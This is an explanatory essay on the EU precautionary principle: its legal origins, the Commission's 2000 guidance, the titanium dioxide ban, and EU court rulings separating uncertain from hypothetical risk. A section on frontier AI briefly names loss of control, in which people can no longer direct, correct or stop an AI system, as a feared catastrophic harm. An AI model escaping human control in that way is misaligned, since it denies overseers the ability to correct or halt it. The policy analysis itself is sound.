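# The European precautionary principle in arguments about frontier AI risk

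## What the precautionary principle says and how it is applied to AI

Under the precautionary principle, public authorities should not treat scientific uncertainty about a serious risk as a reason to delay protective measures. The principle took shape in German environmental law in the 1970s, entered the treaties of the European Union in 1992, and now appears in EU legislation on chemicals, pesticides, food safety and genetically modified organisms. More recently, some lawyers, researchers and campaigners have applied it to artificial intelligence, particularly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They argue that nobody can yet say how likely these models are to cause a catastrophe, and that governments should not wait to find out before acting.

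### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Whether that counts as a precautionary argument depends on what people do not know. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) offers a useful way to classify these gaps in knowledge. It is a collection of case studies on hazards that governments were slow to act on.

Asbestos today is a clear case of risk in the strict sense. Doctors know which diseases the dust causes and roughly how often, so removing it is prevention, which means acting against a risk whose existence and causes are known.

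The agency's example of uncertainty is the use of antibiotics in animal feed from 1969 on. Scientists could identify the harm, that people might carry bacteria resistant to the same drugs, but could not estimate its probability. A new pesticide that kills bees in some trials but not in others would be another case of uncertainty.

Ignorance is the state in which nobody has named the harm. This was true until 1974 of the damage that CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, do to the ozone layer. It was also true until 1959 of the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer, and it is true now of a substance that nobody has tested. Whether the label fits a substance therefore depends on the date.

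Writers disagree about where precaution starts. The agency uses "precaution" alone for action under ignorance and calls action under uncertainty "precautionary prevention". The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the EU's main guidance, is narrower. It applies the principle only after somebody has identified a dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the size of the risk. On that reading, scientific uncertainty means that evaluators studied the risk and could not determine its size, so a fear that nobody has examined does not yet qualify.

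The line between precaution and prevention is also unclear. In a passage the OECD quotes, the Commission conceded in 2017 that it is hard to draw sharply because science always involves some doubt. The economists Gollier and Treich, whom the OECD also cites, describe prevention as managing a risk and precaution as managing the wait for better information. Their distinction is probably more helpful for a fast-moving technology, because it focuses on what to do in the meantime.

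### From German air-pollution law to the EU Treaty

The German term for the precautionary principle is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which also translates as "foresight principle". In *The precautionary principle*, a research paper for the European Parliament, Bourguignon (2015) traces it to the drafting of air-pollution law in the 1970s. Bobbert (2025) says one of the causes was that polluted air was killing forests.

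German law already had a rule of danger prevention, which requires the state to avert damage that is foreseeable with reasonable probability. The new principle applies earlier. According to *Precautionary principle* (2021), an explanatory page by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, plausible or serious indications of a risk are enough, even if the state is not convinced that the risk is real. Whoever gives rise to the concern must then refute those indications. The legislature decides separately what the state should do, with options ranging from gathering information to banning a substance.

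Diplomats took up the idea in the 1980s. At a 1987 conference on the North Sea, ministers accepted that they might have to control discharges of the most dangerous substances before anyone had clearly established that the discharges caused harm. In 1990 they promised to act even without scientific evidence proving a causal link.

The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where damage would be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to delay cost-effective protection of the environment. This rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, but does not rule out other reasons, such as a measure costing too much for what it achieves.

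The Maastricht Treaty brought the principle into European law in the same year. The clause was then Article 130r. It became Article 174 in the European Union's *Treaty establishing the European Community (Amsterdam consolidated version)* (1997) and is now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Under Article 191(2), in the consolidated text published by the European Union (2012), Union policy on the environment "shall be based on the precautionary principle". The same sentence lists prevention separately, along with repairing damage at its source and making the polluter pay, so the drafters regarded precaution and prevention as distinct.

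The word "shall" requires environmental lawmakers to follow the principle. But the duty concerns environmental policy, and a rule about AI models does not obviously fall under that heading. The first paragraph of the article does, however, list the protection of human health among the aims of environmental policy.

The Treaty does not define the principle. The Commission compares it in this respect to subsidiarity and proportionality, which lawmakers and ultimately the courts also have to work out in detail.

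Article 191(3) gets less attention but matters nearly as much to anyone who wants to apply the principle to AI. It requires the Union, when preparing environmental policy, to take account of available scientific and technical data, environmental conditions in its various regions, economic and social development, and "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action". The last phrase means that a government must consider both what might be lost if it does nothing and what people lose if it intervenes. The duty to "take account of" these factors is weaker than a requirement that benefits exceed costs. Because the duty covers only "available" data, lawmakers need not wait for more, but they cannot ignore the data that exist.

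### Three strengths of the principle

People who invoke the principle often mean different things by it. In *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) sort these meanings into three versions, from mild to aggressive, and object to each.

The mild version of the precautionary principle, as in Principle 15, is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Wiener and Rogers do not dispute this, but they think it gives regulators little guidance. Regulators never have full scientific certainty, so the rule rebuts one bad argument for waiting without helping them choose what to do.

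Under the middle version, uncertainty justifies action, so an authority may intervene even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. The objection to this version is more practical, because when the cause of a harm is unclear, so is the measure that would prevent it. A regulator could therefore be allowed to act without knowing where to start.

Under the aggressive version, uncertainty obliges the regulator to forbid an activity until its proponent has shown that the risk is nil, or at least acceptable. Those are very different standards, and advocates do not always say which they mean. Bourguignon's formulation is the stricter one, with legislation in force until somebody proves the absence of hazard. There is a good reason to shift the burden of proof to producers, since they usually know the most about their products and can find out more at the lowest cost. That seems true of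 AI developers, who hold the model and the records of its training. However, Wiener and Rogers warn that too demanding a standard of proof amounts to over-regulation. They add that the rule may defeat itself, because regulating is also an activity with side effects that nobody fully knows, so supporters of a precautionary ban would first have to prove that the ban is safe.

This last version combines a duty on the authority to act with a duty on the producer to supply the evidence, though either can be imposed without the other. Systems of prior authorisation place the second duty on firms for particular classes of product. The Commission allows for this in its guidance but refuses to make it a general rule.

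The versions also differ in how much evidence they require. Bourguignon reproduces a scale that puts the Rio Declaration near the top, where proof is almost complete, and the 1990 North Sea declaration near the bottom, where evidence is only beginning to accumulate. The placement is debatable, but it reveals a common mistake, in which an advocate quotes Rio and then relies on evidence that would meet only the North Sea standard. Bourguignon also cautions that such scales leave out how severe the harm would be and how much is at stake, which may be decisive when uncertainty is large. This omission is serious for AI because advocates argue mostly from the severity of the harm.

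A treaty clause does not determine how cautious a government will be in practice. Wiener and Rogers found that Europe was stricter than the United States on growth hormones in beef but less strict on mad cow disease in donated blood. They concluded that neither was more precautionary overall.

### The argument for frontier AI

A model that counts as "frontier" one year may not the next. Frontier models are all general-purpose. The same system can write software, answer questions in biology and operate other programs, so its developer cannot test it against one intended use, as a manufacturer tests a pesticide.

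The discussion focuses mainly on three harms: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A model could find and exploit weaknesses in software faster than defenders repair them. People also fear that a model could supply expertise that a would-be biological attacker lacks. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens are familiar, but it is unclear how much a model adds to what attackers could do without one. This is uncertainty in the European Environment Agency's sense. A permanent loss of control over a very capable system is harder to classify, because there is no series of past cases from which to estimate its frequency, and experts disagree about whether or how it would happen. It falls at the far end of uncertainty rather than under pure ignorance, because the harm has been identified.

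Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, rest a legal duty on the most extreme harm, human extinction. They are law professors writing about international law, and they grant that most experts who give warning do not call this outcome probable, only impossible to discount. A version addressed to the EU has to pass through EU law, and it needs four premises:

1. The precautionary principle applies to AI.
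2. The risk from frontier AI rests on more than conjecture.
3. Precaution is a sound rule when probabilities are unknown.
4. The measures sought are proportionate, that is, suitable for their aim, necessary and not excessive.

The conclusion is that EU institutions may, or must, act now.

The opening premise is contestable because Article 191 ties the principle to the environment. The Commission and the EU courts have extended it to public health, which a pathogen designed with a model's help would plainly threaten. An attack on a payment system would not threaten health, or not directly. Losing this premise would weaken the advocates' case less than it might seem, because EU lawmakers could still regulate AI cautiously if they had another basis in the treaties. But advocates could no longer claim that the law already directs lawmakers towards caution.

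The argument depends more on the second premise. Druzin and colleagues begin from a general agreement that the risk of extinction is not zero. That is not enough, because hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero, and critics of the principle, according to Bourguignon, complain that it could apply to any activity for just that reason. The EU courts prevent this by rejecting measures against a purely hypothetical risk, one based on conjecture without scientific support. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This is evidence of what researchers believe, but their reasons would still need to be examined.

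The amount of evidence needed to justify precaution is partly a political choice. The European Environment Agency describes levels of proof that run from "reasonable grounds for concern" up to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law. It would base the choice on the size of the harm, the claimed benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. An advocate can fairly argue that a harm as large as extinction calls for a low level of proof, though even that requires some evidence.

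The third premise is a question of decision theory more than of law, because a rule can bind a legislature and still be bad. Regulators can mistakenly clear something harmful (a false negative) or restrict something harmless (a false positive). Page argued in 1978 that they should lean towards restriction, because a false negative harms health and nature while a false positive only loses money. Wiener and Rogers reply that restrictions can harm health and nature too. Applied to AI, their point would be that delaying a model also delays any medicines or software repairs it would have produced, and that if nobody knows the probabilities on either side, it is unclear which choice is the cautious one. The natural answer is that delayed benefits can still arrive, whereas extinction is permanent. This answer is strong for extinction and irreversible loss of control, but much weaker for a cyberattack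 from which a country recovers within months.

No one can judge proportionality until a specific measure is proposed. A duty to report accidents and a ban on training new models would both count as acting now, but the same evidence could justify the reporting duty and fall far short of justifying the ban.

The precautionary principle can also permit action without requiring it. The mild version only stops the EU from citing incomplete science as its reason to wait, while the middle version permits action. To establish an obligation to act, advocates need either the aggressive version or a duty from elsewhere in the law. Druzin and colleagues rely on such a duty by combining the precautionary principle with the right to life.

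## What the Commission's guidance of 2000 requires

The European Commission's guidance combines the mild and middle versions of the principle and never obliges officials to adopt a measure. Most of the text concerns procedure: what officials must find out first, who decides, and what limits apply to their decision. The Commission offered it only as general guidance that does not affect the Treaty or existing legislation.

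### Why the Commission wrote it

Some of the pressure for guidance came from inside Europe, where the crisis over BSE (mad cow disease) had damaged trust in food regulation. The EU had banned exports of British beef while the risk to people was still uncertain. According to CORDIS's *Commission accepts precautionary principle for BSE*, acting commissioner Emma Bonino told the European Parliament that the Commission endorsed the principle for this crisis. In its press release on the Communication, the Commission conceded that the public had lost confidence because decisions, or failures to decide, lacked full scientific support. National ministers had already asked in April 1999 for "clear and effective guidelines".

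Critics outside Europe complained that the EU used the principle too freely. The United States had challenged the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and genetically modified crops were causing a similar dispute. Trading partners suspected the EU of protecting its farmers in the name of safety. European Sources Online's *The European Commission unveiled its long-awaited policy paper on the precautionary principle* (2000) described the Communication as a defence against attacks from industry, the US and the WTO. But one of the Commission's stated aims was to prevent "unwarranted recourse" to the principle. edie's *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use* reports that environmentalists accused the Commission of taking its decisions behind closed doors.

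The trade disputes influenced the guidance. The WTO agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health normally requires scientific evidence for a restriction. When the evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally if it seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The Commission set similar conditions. It also relied on a ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body in the hormones case that a risk assessment need not be quantitative or show a minimum degree of risk.

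### From a suspected harm to a political decision

The procedure starts when somebody identifies a harmful effect that a product, process or phenomenon might have.

The next step is a scientific evaluation, which should be "as complete as possible" and has four parts. Evaluators identify the hazard, describe how severe it is and at what dose it appears, estimate how many people or ecosystems come into contact with it, and combine these findings into an overall estimate of the risk. The Commission wants them to attempt all four before anyone acts, but accepts that they will not always succeed.

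The evaluators then state what they still do not know. Where possible, they write a report on the existing knowledge, how reliable it is, and what further research is needed. A minority view deserves attention if the scientists who hold it are credible and have a good reputation.

The Commission distinguishes the precautionary principle from the ordinary caution of scientists. Toxicologists routinely build in safety factors, for example when they use animal data to set a daily limit for people. Decision-makers apply the precautionary principle when the data are too limited for such techniques. Keeping the two separate helps to avoid counting the same doubt twice. The Commission warns that evaluators who add one worst-case assumption to another will exaggerate the real risk.

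The last step is a political decision on whether society should accept the risk, which scientists can inform but not make. Politicians should consider what could happen if they do nothing, decide openly and involve the people affected as early as possible. They may decide not to act, but they cannot justify this by the lack of a proven cause, a known relation between dose and effect, or a calculated probability. They may also fund research, warn the public, issue a recommendation or adopt a binding rule, so invoking the principle does not commit them to a ban.

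### Six conditions on a measure

If the authorities do act, six conditions apply. The breaches in the table are hypothetical.

| Condition | What it requires | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure achieves the chosen level of protection without going further or aiming at zero risk. | A total ban where a limit on exposure would protect people equally well |
| Non-discrimination | Authorities treat like situations alike and different situations differently, unless they have objective grounds. | A ban on an imported food while the identical domestic food stays on sale |
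| Consistency | The measure resembles those already in force in comparable fields where the data are complete. | A ban on a suspect sweetener when a proven hazard of the same size only needs a label |
| Benefits and costs | Authorities compare action with inaction, in the short and long term. | Withdrawal of a disinfectant without asking how many infections would follow |
| Review | Research continues, and authorities re-examine the measure as results arrive. | A ban that stays in force after good studies have cleared the product |
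| Responsibility for evidence | The measure can determine who must produce the missing data. | A restriction "until more is known" under which nobody has to find out more |

Of these conditions, perhaps only the assignment of responsibility for evidence is specific to precaution. The Commission applies the others to all risk management and says that precaution is no excuse for departing from them.

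Proportionality is a weaker limit than it sounds, because measures are judged against the level of protection that the authority itself has chosen. An authority that chooses a very high level can justify very strict measures. It must still prefer a less restrictive option that protects equally well, but there may be few such options when the risk assessment is incomplete, and the Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. The Commission also wants authorities to consider harms that appear only after ten or twenty years, or in later generations, because they can reduce such harms only at the time of exposure.

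The comparison of benefits and costs includes not only economic factors but also whether a measure would work and whether the public would accept it. Health carries more weight than money. The measure must still bring an overall advantage in reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

The review condition sets no expiry date. A measure may remain in place as long as the data are inconclusive and society considers the risk too high. If research never settles the question, a provisional measure could last indefinitely, so it matters who has to do the research.

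### Who has to produce the evidence

Medicines, pesticides and food additives need authorisation before they can be sold, and lawmakers treat them as dangerous until companies have done the work to show that they are safe. Until the risk to health can be evaluated with sufficient certainty, the authorities may approve a substance only for tests.

Where no such system exists, consumers, citizens or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. A precautionary measure can shift the burden of proof to the producer or importer, but the Commission wants authorities to decide this case by case. It also wants companies with an economic interest in a product to be able to fund the research voluntarily.

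The European Union's official summary of the Communication refers to requiring producers to prove "the absence of danger", but the Communication mostly refers to requiring them to produce the evidence for a fuller risk assessment. The second demand is more reasonable, because the Commission says that zero risk rarely exists.

### Article 7 of the General Food Law

Two years later, EU lawmakers turned part of this guidance into binding law for food. Article 7 of the General Food Law (European Union, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002*, consolidated text, 2021) applies where an assessment of the available information has identified possible harm to health "but scientific uncertainty persists". Authorities may then adopt provisional measures until they have the information for a more comprehensive assessment.

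The measures must be proportionate and must restrict trade no more than the chosen level of health protection requires. Authorities must also consider what is technically and economically feasible. Article 7 is narrower than the guidance, which also covers the environment and animal and plant health, but it has the force of law. Like the guidance, it does not oblige authorities to act, providing only that they "may" adopt measures.

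The Commission does not appear to have revised or replaced the Communication. A July 2026 copy of the European Union's summary still lists the 2000 text as the main document. The General Food Law is also not on the list of laws that the Commission now wants to simplify. The Commission's *Simplification Omnibus Package* (2025) accompanies a proposal to amend ten other regulations, and in September 2026 the Commission still described that proposal as awaiting review by Parliament and the Council.

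### The procedure applied to a food colouring

Titanium dioxide, or E171 on European labels, is a white pigment that manufacturers used in sweets, icing and sauces. The worrying animal study was *Food-grade TiO2 impairs intestinal and systemic immune homeostasis, initiates preneoplastic lesions* (Bettini, Boutet-Robinet and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave rats E171 in drinking water for 100 days, at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Four of the 11 treated rats, and none of the controls, developed aberrant crypt foci, which are small clusters of abnormal glands in the colon that can precede cancer. The researchers described their doses as close to human intake, though the estimates they cite for young children are only 1 to 3 milligrams. The lesions were enough to identify a potentially harmful effect.

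In March 2018 the Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to evaluate this and three other studies. *Evaluation of four new studies on the potential toxicity of titanium dioxide* (Younes, Aggett and colleagues, 2018) identified several weaknesses. Pigment in water may behave differently from pigment in food. Another study had not reproduced the effect, older cancer studies in mice and rats were negative, and earlier research suggested that the number and size of such foci do not predict tumours.

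The panel also stated the remaining uncertainty. It said the four studies raised "some concerns", but not enough to reopen its earlier opinion on the additive's safety. It recommended checking for precancerous changes in a reproductive study that industry was already due to carry out.

Brussels and Paris made different political decisions. France had asked the Commission in February 2018 for an emergency suspension of E171, but the Commission left the authorisation unchanged after EFSA's opinion. France then suspended E171 on its own in April 2019. Replying to Batho's parliamentary question, *Suspension de la mise sur le marché de l'E171*, the French government said that its national agency still lacked the data to remove the uncertainty, and that a precautionary approach was needed for public health.

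EFSA changed its view in 2021. According to EFSA's *Titanium dioxide*, the evidence of general toxic effects was inconclusive, but the panel could no longer rule out that the particles damage DNA, so it could not set a safe daily intake. The panel reached this conclusion after reviewing thousands of studies, not just one rat study, and after applying newer guidance on nanoparticles to a food additive for the first time.

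The Commission then withdrew the authorisation for food in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/63* (2022). The regulation is based on the rules for food additives and mentions neither the precautionary principle nor Article 7, but it can still serve to test the six conditions.

The ban on E171 seems proportionate, because the additive only improves the look of food and the obvious milder option, a daily limit, was unavailable without a known safe intake. EFSA had found no immediate health concern, so manufacturers got six months to adapt. The ban covers food from any country, which satisfies non-discrimination. On consistency, the guidance of 2000 describes refusing to set a daily limit for substances known to damage DNA as normal scientific practice. Refusing to set one for a substance only suspected of damaging DNA is stricter, but the result is comparable.

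Benefits and costs mattered most for medicines, because the pigment coats many essential tablets. The European Medicines Agency warned that requiring manufacturers to replace it would almost certainly cause significant shortages. The Commission therefore provisionally continued to allow the pigment in medicines, even though the same doubt about safety led to a ban on another use.

The regulation follows the guidance less closely on review. It commits the Commission to reconsider the medicines exemption within three years but sets no date for reconsidering the food ban. This may be because EFSA had not identified any new study that could remove the concern. Responsibility for producing the evidence was clear from the start, because food additives need prior authorisation. The Commission had called for data in 2017, and a group of companies supplied the reproductive study.

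### What the guidance leaves open

The guidance sets no clear minimum for how serious the harm must be. The Rio Declaration refers to serious or irreversible damage, whereas the Commission mainly asks whether the possible effects are inconsistent with the chosen level of protection. The guidance mentions "serious consequences" once, when explaining how the process begins, but doesn't define the phrase.

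The Communication is also inexact about how much evidence is enough. It requires at least "reasonable grounds for concern" after a preliminary scientific evaluation, but gives no scale for judging when concern is reasonable. Béatrice Patrie, who reported on the Communication for the European Parliament, asked for clarification of this aspect in December 2000, according to CORDIS's *MEP requests clarification of precautionary principle*. Garnett and Parsons's *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* later examined whether EU practice was consistent, and two of its three points of comparison were severity of harm and standard of evidence.

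An authority could follow the Commission's procedure faithfully and reach any of the decisions made about the additive E171. France acted in 2019 on doubts that had not led the Commission to act a year earlier. The French government pointed to newer studies, but EFSA replied that the French agency had mostly repeated known gaps in the data. EFSA later changed its opinion, yet in January 2022, after two independent committees had reviewed the question, the United Kingdom still allowed the additive, as FoodNavigator's *EU titanium dioxide ban enters into force* (2022) reported.

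## How the EU courts separate uncertain from hypothetical risk

The Commission left others to decide when grounds for concern are reasonable. Judges have made many of these decisions, because companies and governments that lose from a precautionary measure can ask the EU courts to annul it. The General Court, called the Court of First Instance until 2009, hears most challenges by companies. The Court of Justice hears appeals from it and answers questions from national courts. Both courts let authorities act on an uncertain risk but not on a hypothetical one, though the distinction can be hard to apply.

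### The BSE judgments

On 20 March 1996 a committee of independent scientists advising the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. They had no direct evidence that the patients had caught it from cattle with BSE, but they called exposure to BSE "the most likely explanation at present". Two days later the EU's veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove transmission to humans. On 27 March the Commission banned exports of British cattle, beef and derived products to every country.

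In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), the British government asked the European Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision. It argued that BSE had been around for years, that earlier controls already assumed a danger to people, and that any remaining risk was negligible. The judges disagreed because, in their view, the scientists' statement had changed what people knew. The link to the human disease "had ceased to be a theoretical hypothesis and had become a possibility".

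They then set out the rule that where the existence or extent of a risk to health is uncertain, the institutions may act without waiting until "the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". Later courts have repeated this rule. The European Court of Justice applied the same rule to decide *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1998), a parallel challenge by British farmers and exporters. In the British government's case, the judges traced the rule to the Treaty's environment article, citing its aims of protecting health and acting preventively, without mentioning the precautionary principle.

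The rule permits action, and the judges gave weight to how the Commission had used that permission. The ban was a temporary emergency measure, and the Commission had promised to review it after further scientific study. The judges also went through the banned products one by one. For beef, they cited a veterinary committee member who thought the data, from only nine cattle, were too limited to show that muscle meat was safe. They added that unannounced inspections had found many slaughterhouses breaking the existing rules, so it was doubtful whether those rules protected anyone.

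The reasoning was weaker for semen and embryos. The judges accepted that nobody had "definitively excluded" transmission from parent to calf, although Britain said the veterinary committee had already cleared semen. Taken alone, this reasoning comes close to letting an authority demand zero risk, which the Court of First Instance ruled out four years later.

### Pfizer and the bar on conjecture

Virginiamycin is an antibiotic that farmers mixed into animal feed to make livestock grow faster. It belongs to the streptogramins, a family of drugs that doctors can also use against human infections. As with earlier antibiotics in feed, the fear was that resistance would pass from animals to people and leave doctors with one fewer treatment.

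Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle: New Developments in the Case Law of the Court of First Instance* that Denmark had banned the additive virginiamycin based on a report by its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory conceded that Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, so there was no acute threat, but warned that this could change. The Commission then consulted the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), which advised in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. SCAN also said that nobody could complete a risk assessment without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people.

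A week later Denmark submitted the results of an experiment on live rats, which gave new evidence that the resistance could transfer. SCAN replied briefly that the experiment added nothing new. In December 1998 the Council nevertheless withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives, describing the ban as an interim precaution.

Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued. It first asked the court to suspend the ban until judgment, but the court's president refused in June 1999. According to a press release from the European Court of Justice, he reasoned that a transfer of resistance could not be ruled out and would have very serious consequences for public health.

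In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. It held that an authority doesn't need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or how serious the harm would be. Otherwise the authority could act only once the harm had begun, which would defeat the purpose of the precautionary principle. But the court also held that an authority may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on scientifically unverified conjecture. It may act only if the available data adequately support the concern, though they need not prove it.

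The judges also rejected zero risk as a standard, because no scientist can prove that an antibiotic in feed carries no risk now or in the future. If an authority could insist on such proof, it could ban any additive without evidence of risk. An authority may choose a very low level of acceptable risk, but it must be one that a product could in principle meet.

Pfizer argued that the Council had overridden its own experts. The court answered that SCAN only advises. Its members have scientific legitimacy but are not accountable to voters, and deciding which risks society should accept is a political task. Still, an institution that disregards an expert opinion must give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council had relied on parts of SCAN's analysis and could cite three studies linking the additive to resistance in people.

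The judges also dismissed Pfizer's attempts to play down the harm. Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, but the Council had to consider the whole Community, and resistance is "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". New antibiotics might replace the old ones, but medicine benefits from having several antibiotics available. The infections mostly threatened patients with weak immune systems, but those patients most need protection.

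The court applied the requirement for expert advice flexibly. It said that only exceptional circumstances could excuse the failure to get a proper SCAN opinion on the rat study, but found that these existed because the institutions were already well informed. In the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided on the same day, SCAN had given no opinion on banning bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics. The judges accepted its opinions on the other antibiotics, together with reports by international and national bodies, as a substitute. Segnana approves of this balance because he thinks the duty to consult experts guards against arbitrary bans, while the final judgment rightly stays with politicians.

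Put as questions, the test that comes out of these judgments is this:

1. Has somebody identified a specific harmful effect?
2. Have independent experts assessed the risk as thoroughly as the data and the available time allow, using the most recent international research?
3. Does their assessment leave the existence or size of the risk open?
4. Do the data available on the day of the decision support the concern, even though they do not prove it?
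5. Has the authority compared the risk with a level it considers acceptable, and is that level above zero?
6. If the authority departs from its scientific advisers, are its reasons of comparable scientific quality?

The fourth question separates uncertain from hypothetical risk, and the courts have never set a numerical threshold for it. In the BSE case, the evidence pointing towards harm included ten unusual patients, and in Pfizer it included resistance moving between bacteria in rats. It is unclear whether a good theoretical argument alone would have been enough. A measure that passes all six questions must still be proportionate and meet the other general conditions in the Commission's guidance.

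### Fortified food, maize and pesticides

In *Commission v Denmark* (2003), the Court of Justice ruled against Denmark for banning the sale of food with added vitamins or minerals unless its population needed the extra nutrients. The ban applied even to food lawfully sold elsewhere in the EU. The Court accepted that too much of some nutrients could be harmful and that a state may require authorisation before sale. But it required Denmark to show a real risk using the latest scientific data, and Denmark had not done so. A lack of nutritional need does not make a food harmful. Denmark had also applied its rule to all vitamins and minerals without asking which were dangerous and in what amounts.

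The judges said that a state may restrict a product without certainty that it is harmful, if studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise and real harm remains likely should the risk materialise. Denmark lost because it had not done the studies for most of what it banned. The Netherlands lost a similar case over breakfast cereals in 2004. According to Garnett and Parsons, the Commission relied on an earlier precedent in that case and insisted on credible evidence of serious harm, assessed case by case.

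Genetically modified crops are a harder case because EU experts assess them before anyone may grow or sell them. In 2013 Italy asked the Commission to ban MON 810, an authorised insect-resistant maize, as an emergency measure. The Commission saw no need, but Italy banned the maize anyway. EFSA later found no new scientific evidence to support Italy's request. Italy prosecuted Giorgio Fidenato and two other farmers for planting the maize.

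In *Fidenato* (2017) the Court of Justice ruled that a state cannot use the precautionary principle to lower the threshold lawmakers have set for emergency measures. It must be evident that the product is likely to pose a serious risk. Article 7 of the General Food Law sets a lower threshold and could not replace this one. The judges reasoned that experts had already examined the maize in this case in full before the EU authorised it, so an authority needs more than the uncertainty that remained at the time to reverse the result in an emergency.

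The judges in *Fidenato* refused to let a state cite precaution to avoid the conditions of the legislation it is using, which is narrower than a ban on precaution for authorised products. In an earlier case about Italian restrictions on modified maize, the European Court of Justice had held that a state could use the safeguard clause for novel foods whichever procedure had put the food on the market. By the time of *Fidenato*, EU lawmakers had also given states a separate right to keep modified crops out of their fields on grounds such as land use or farm policy.

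The restrictions on neonicotinoids, which were already on the market, met the test. These insecticides spread through the whole plant, including its pollen and nectar. In 2013 the Commission restricted three of them on crops that attract bees, such as oilseed rape and sunflowers, after EFSA identified high acute risks to bees from some uses and gaps in the data for others. Their makers, Bayer and Syngenta, sued.

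The General Court rejected both actions in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018). Since the substances had already been approved, the Commission had to show that the conclusion behind the approval no longer held. Solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts about the substances' safety was enough, and the Commission did not have to resolve those doubts first. Bayer appealed, and in 2021 the Court of Justice confirmed that an authority acting under the precautionary principle need not wait for an exhaustive risk assessment. Regulators can therefore restrict a product they have already approved, but the evidence has to be new or newly understood.

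The General Court ruled largely for the chemical company BASF in *BASF Agro v Commission* (2018), on the same day it ruled against Bayer. The Commission had restricted fipronil, another insecticide, over the same worry about bees, but had not compared the likely benefits and harms of the restriction with those of doing nothing. In the Bayer case, the Commission had at least considered those consequences.

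The judges described the comparison of benefits and costs in the 2000 guidance as a specific expression of the principle of proportionality, so the Commission could not treat it as optional. Because the Commission had omitted it, they annulled most of the restrictions. The assessment need not be a detailed economic study, and the authority has wide discretion over how to make it. But the authority must still consider the effects of its measures, even when it has good evidence of a risk.

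### Review for manifest error

An EU institution that has to weigh complex evidence has what the European Court of Justice in the BSE case called "a wide measure of discretion", so in disputes like Pfizer's the judges do not decide which scientists are right. They annul a measure only if the institution made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. To prove a manifest error, a challenger has to do more than make a better argument; it has to produce evidence that makes the institution's assessment of the facts implausible.

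This standard helps whichever institution took the decision. If two respectable groups of scientists disagree, the Council can follow the more worried group, as it did over virginiamycin, and the company will struggle to overturn the result. But the Council could also have followed SCAN and left the additive on sale, and anyone who challenged that decision to seek a ban would have faced the same standard.

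The Commission relaxed its rules on scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats related to BSE. Farmers no longer had to destroy every flock with a case, and under certain conditions meat from an affected flock could enter the food chain after testing. France challenged the change in court, arguing that the tests were imperfect and that scientists could not exclude a danger to people. The General Court dismissed the action in *France v Commission* (2011), and the Court of Justice upheld the result two years later. The Commission had considered the remaining risk and was entitled to judge it acceptable.

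The judges are less deferential about how an institution reached its view. The institution must carefully and impartially examine everything relevant to the decision, and a court can check this without choosing between rival scientists. The distinction was decisive in August 2025, when the Court of Justice ruled on the EU's classification of certain titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. It held that the General Court had gone too far by substituting its own view on a technical question about particle density. But it upheld the General Court's annulment of the classification, because the EU's expert committee had not considered all the factors relevant to its calculation. The case concerned hazard classification rather than a precautionary ban, but the same limits on review apply.

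National authorities generally have less discretion than EU institutions. A state that bans a product lawfully sold in the rest of the EU restricts the free movement of goods and must justify that exception with evidence. This may explain Denmark's defeat better than any difference in the science.

### When the principle requires action

The judgments so far concern an authority's power to restrict a product, where either restricting it or leaving it alone can be lawful. If the authority has a duty to act, it breaks the law by failing to do so. A regulator sued by a company cites scientific uncertainty in its defence, but an environmental group suing to enforce a duty cites the same uncertainty against the regulator.

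The clearest duty comes from *Waddenzee* (2004), a case about mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected coastal area where birds feed on shellfish. The Dutch authorities had licensed the fishing for years. Two conservation groups challenged the licences, and a Dutch court asked the Court of Justice what the Habitats Directive, the EU's law on protected natural sites, required. The judges applied the precautionary principle at two stages. First, the authorities must assess a project unless objective information rules out a significant effect on the site. Then they may approve it only if "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" that it will not harm the site's integrity.

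Uncertainty therefore obliges the authority to refuse, although the doubt must be "reasonable", so a doubt without scientific support does not count. This limit partly reconciles the rule, which seems to require proof of safety, with Pfizer, where the Court of First Instance called such proof impossible. The remaining difference comes from the legislation. Lawmakers had chosen to protect these sites very strictly, with an exception for projects of overriding public interest that have no alternative.

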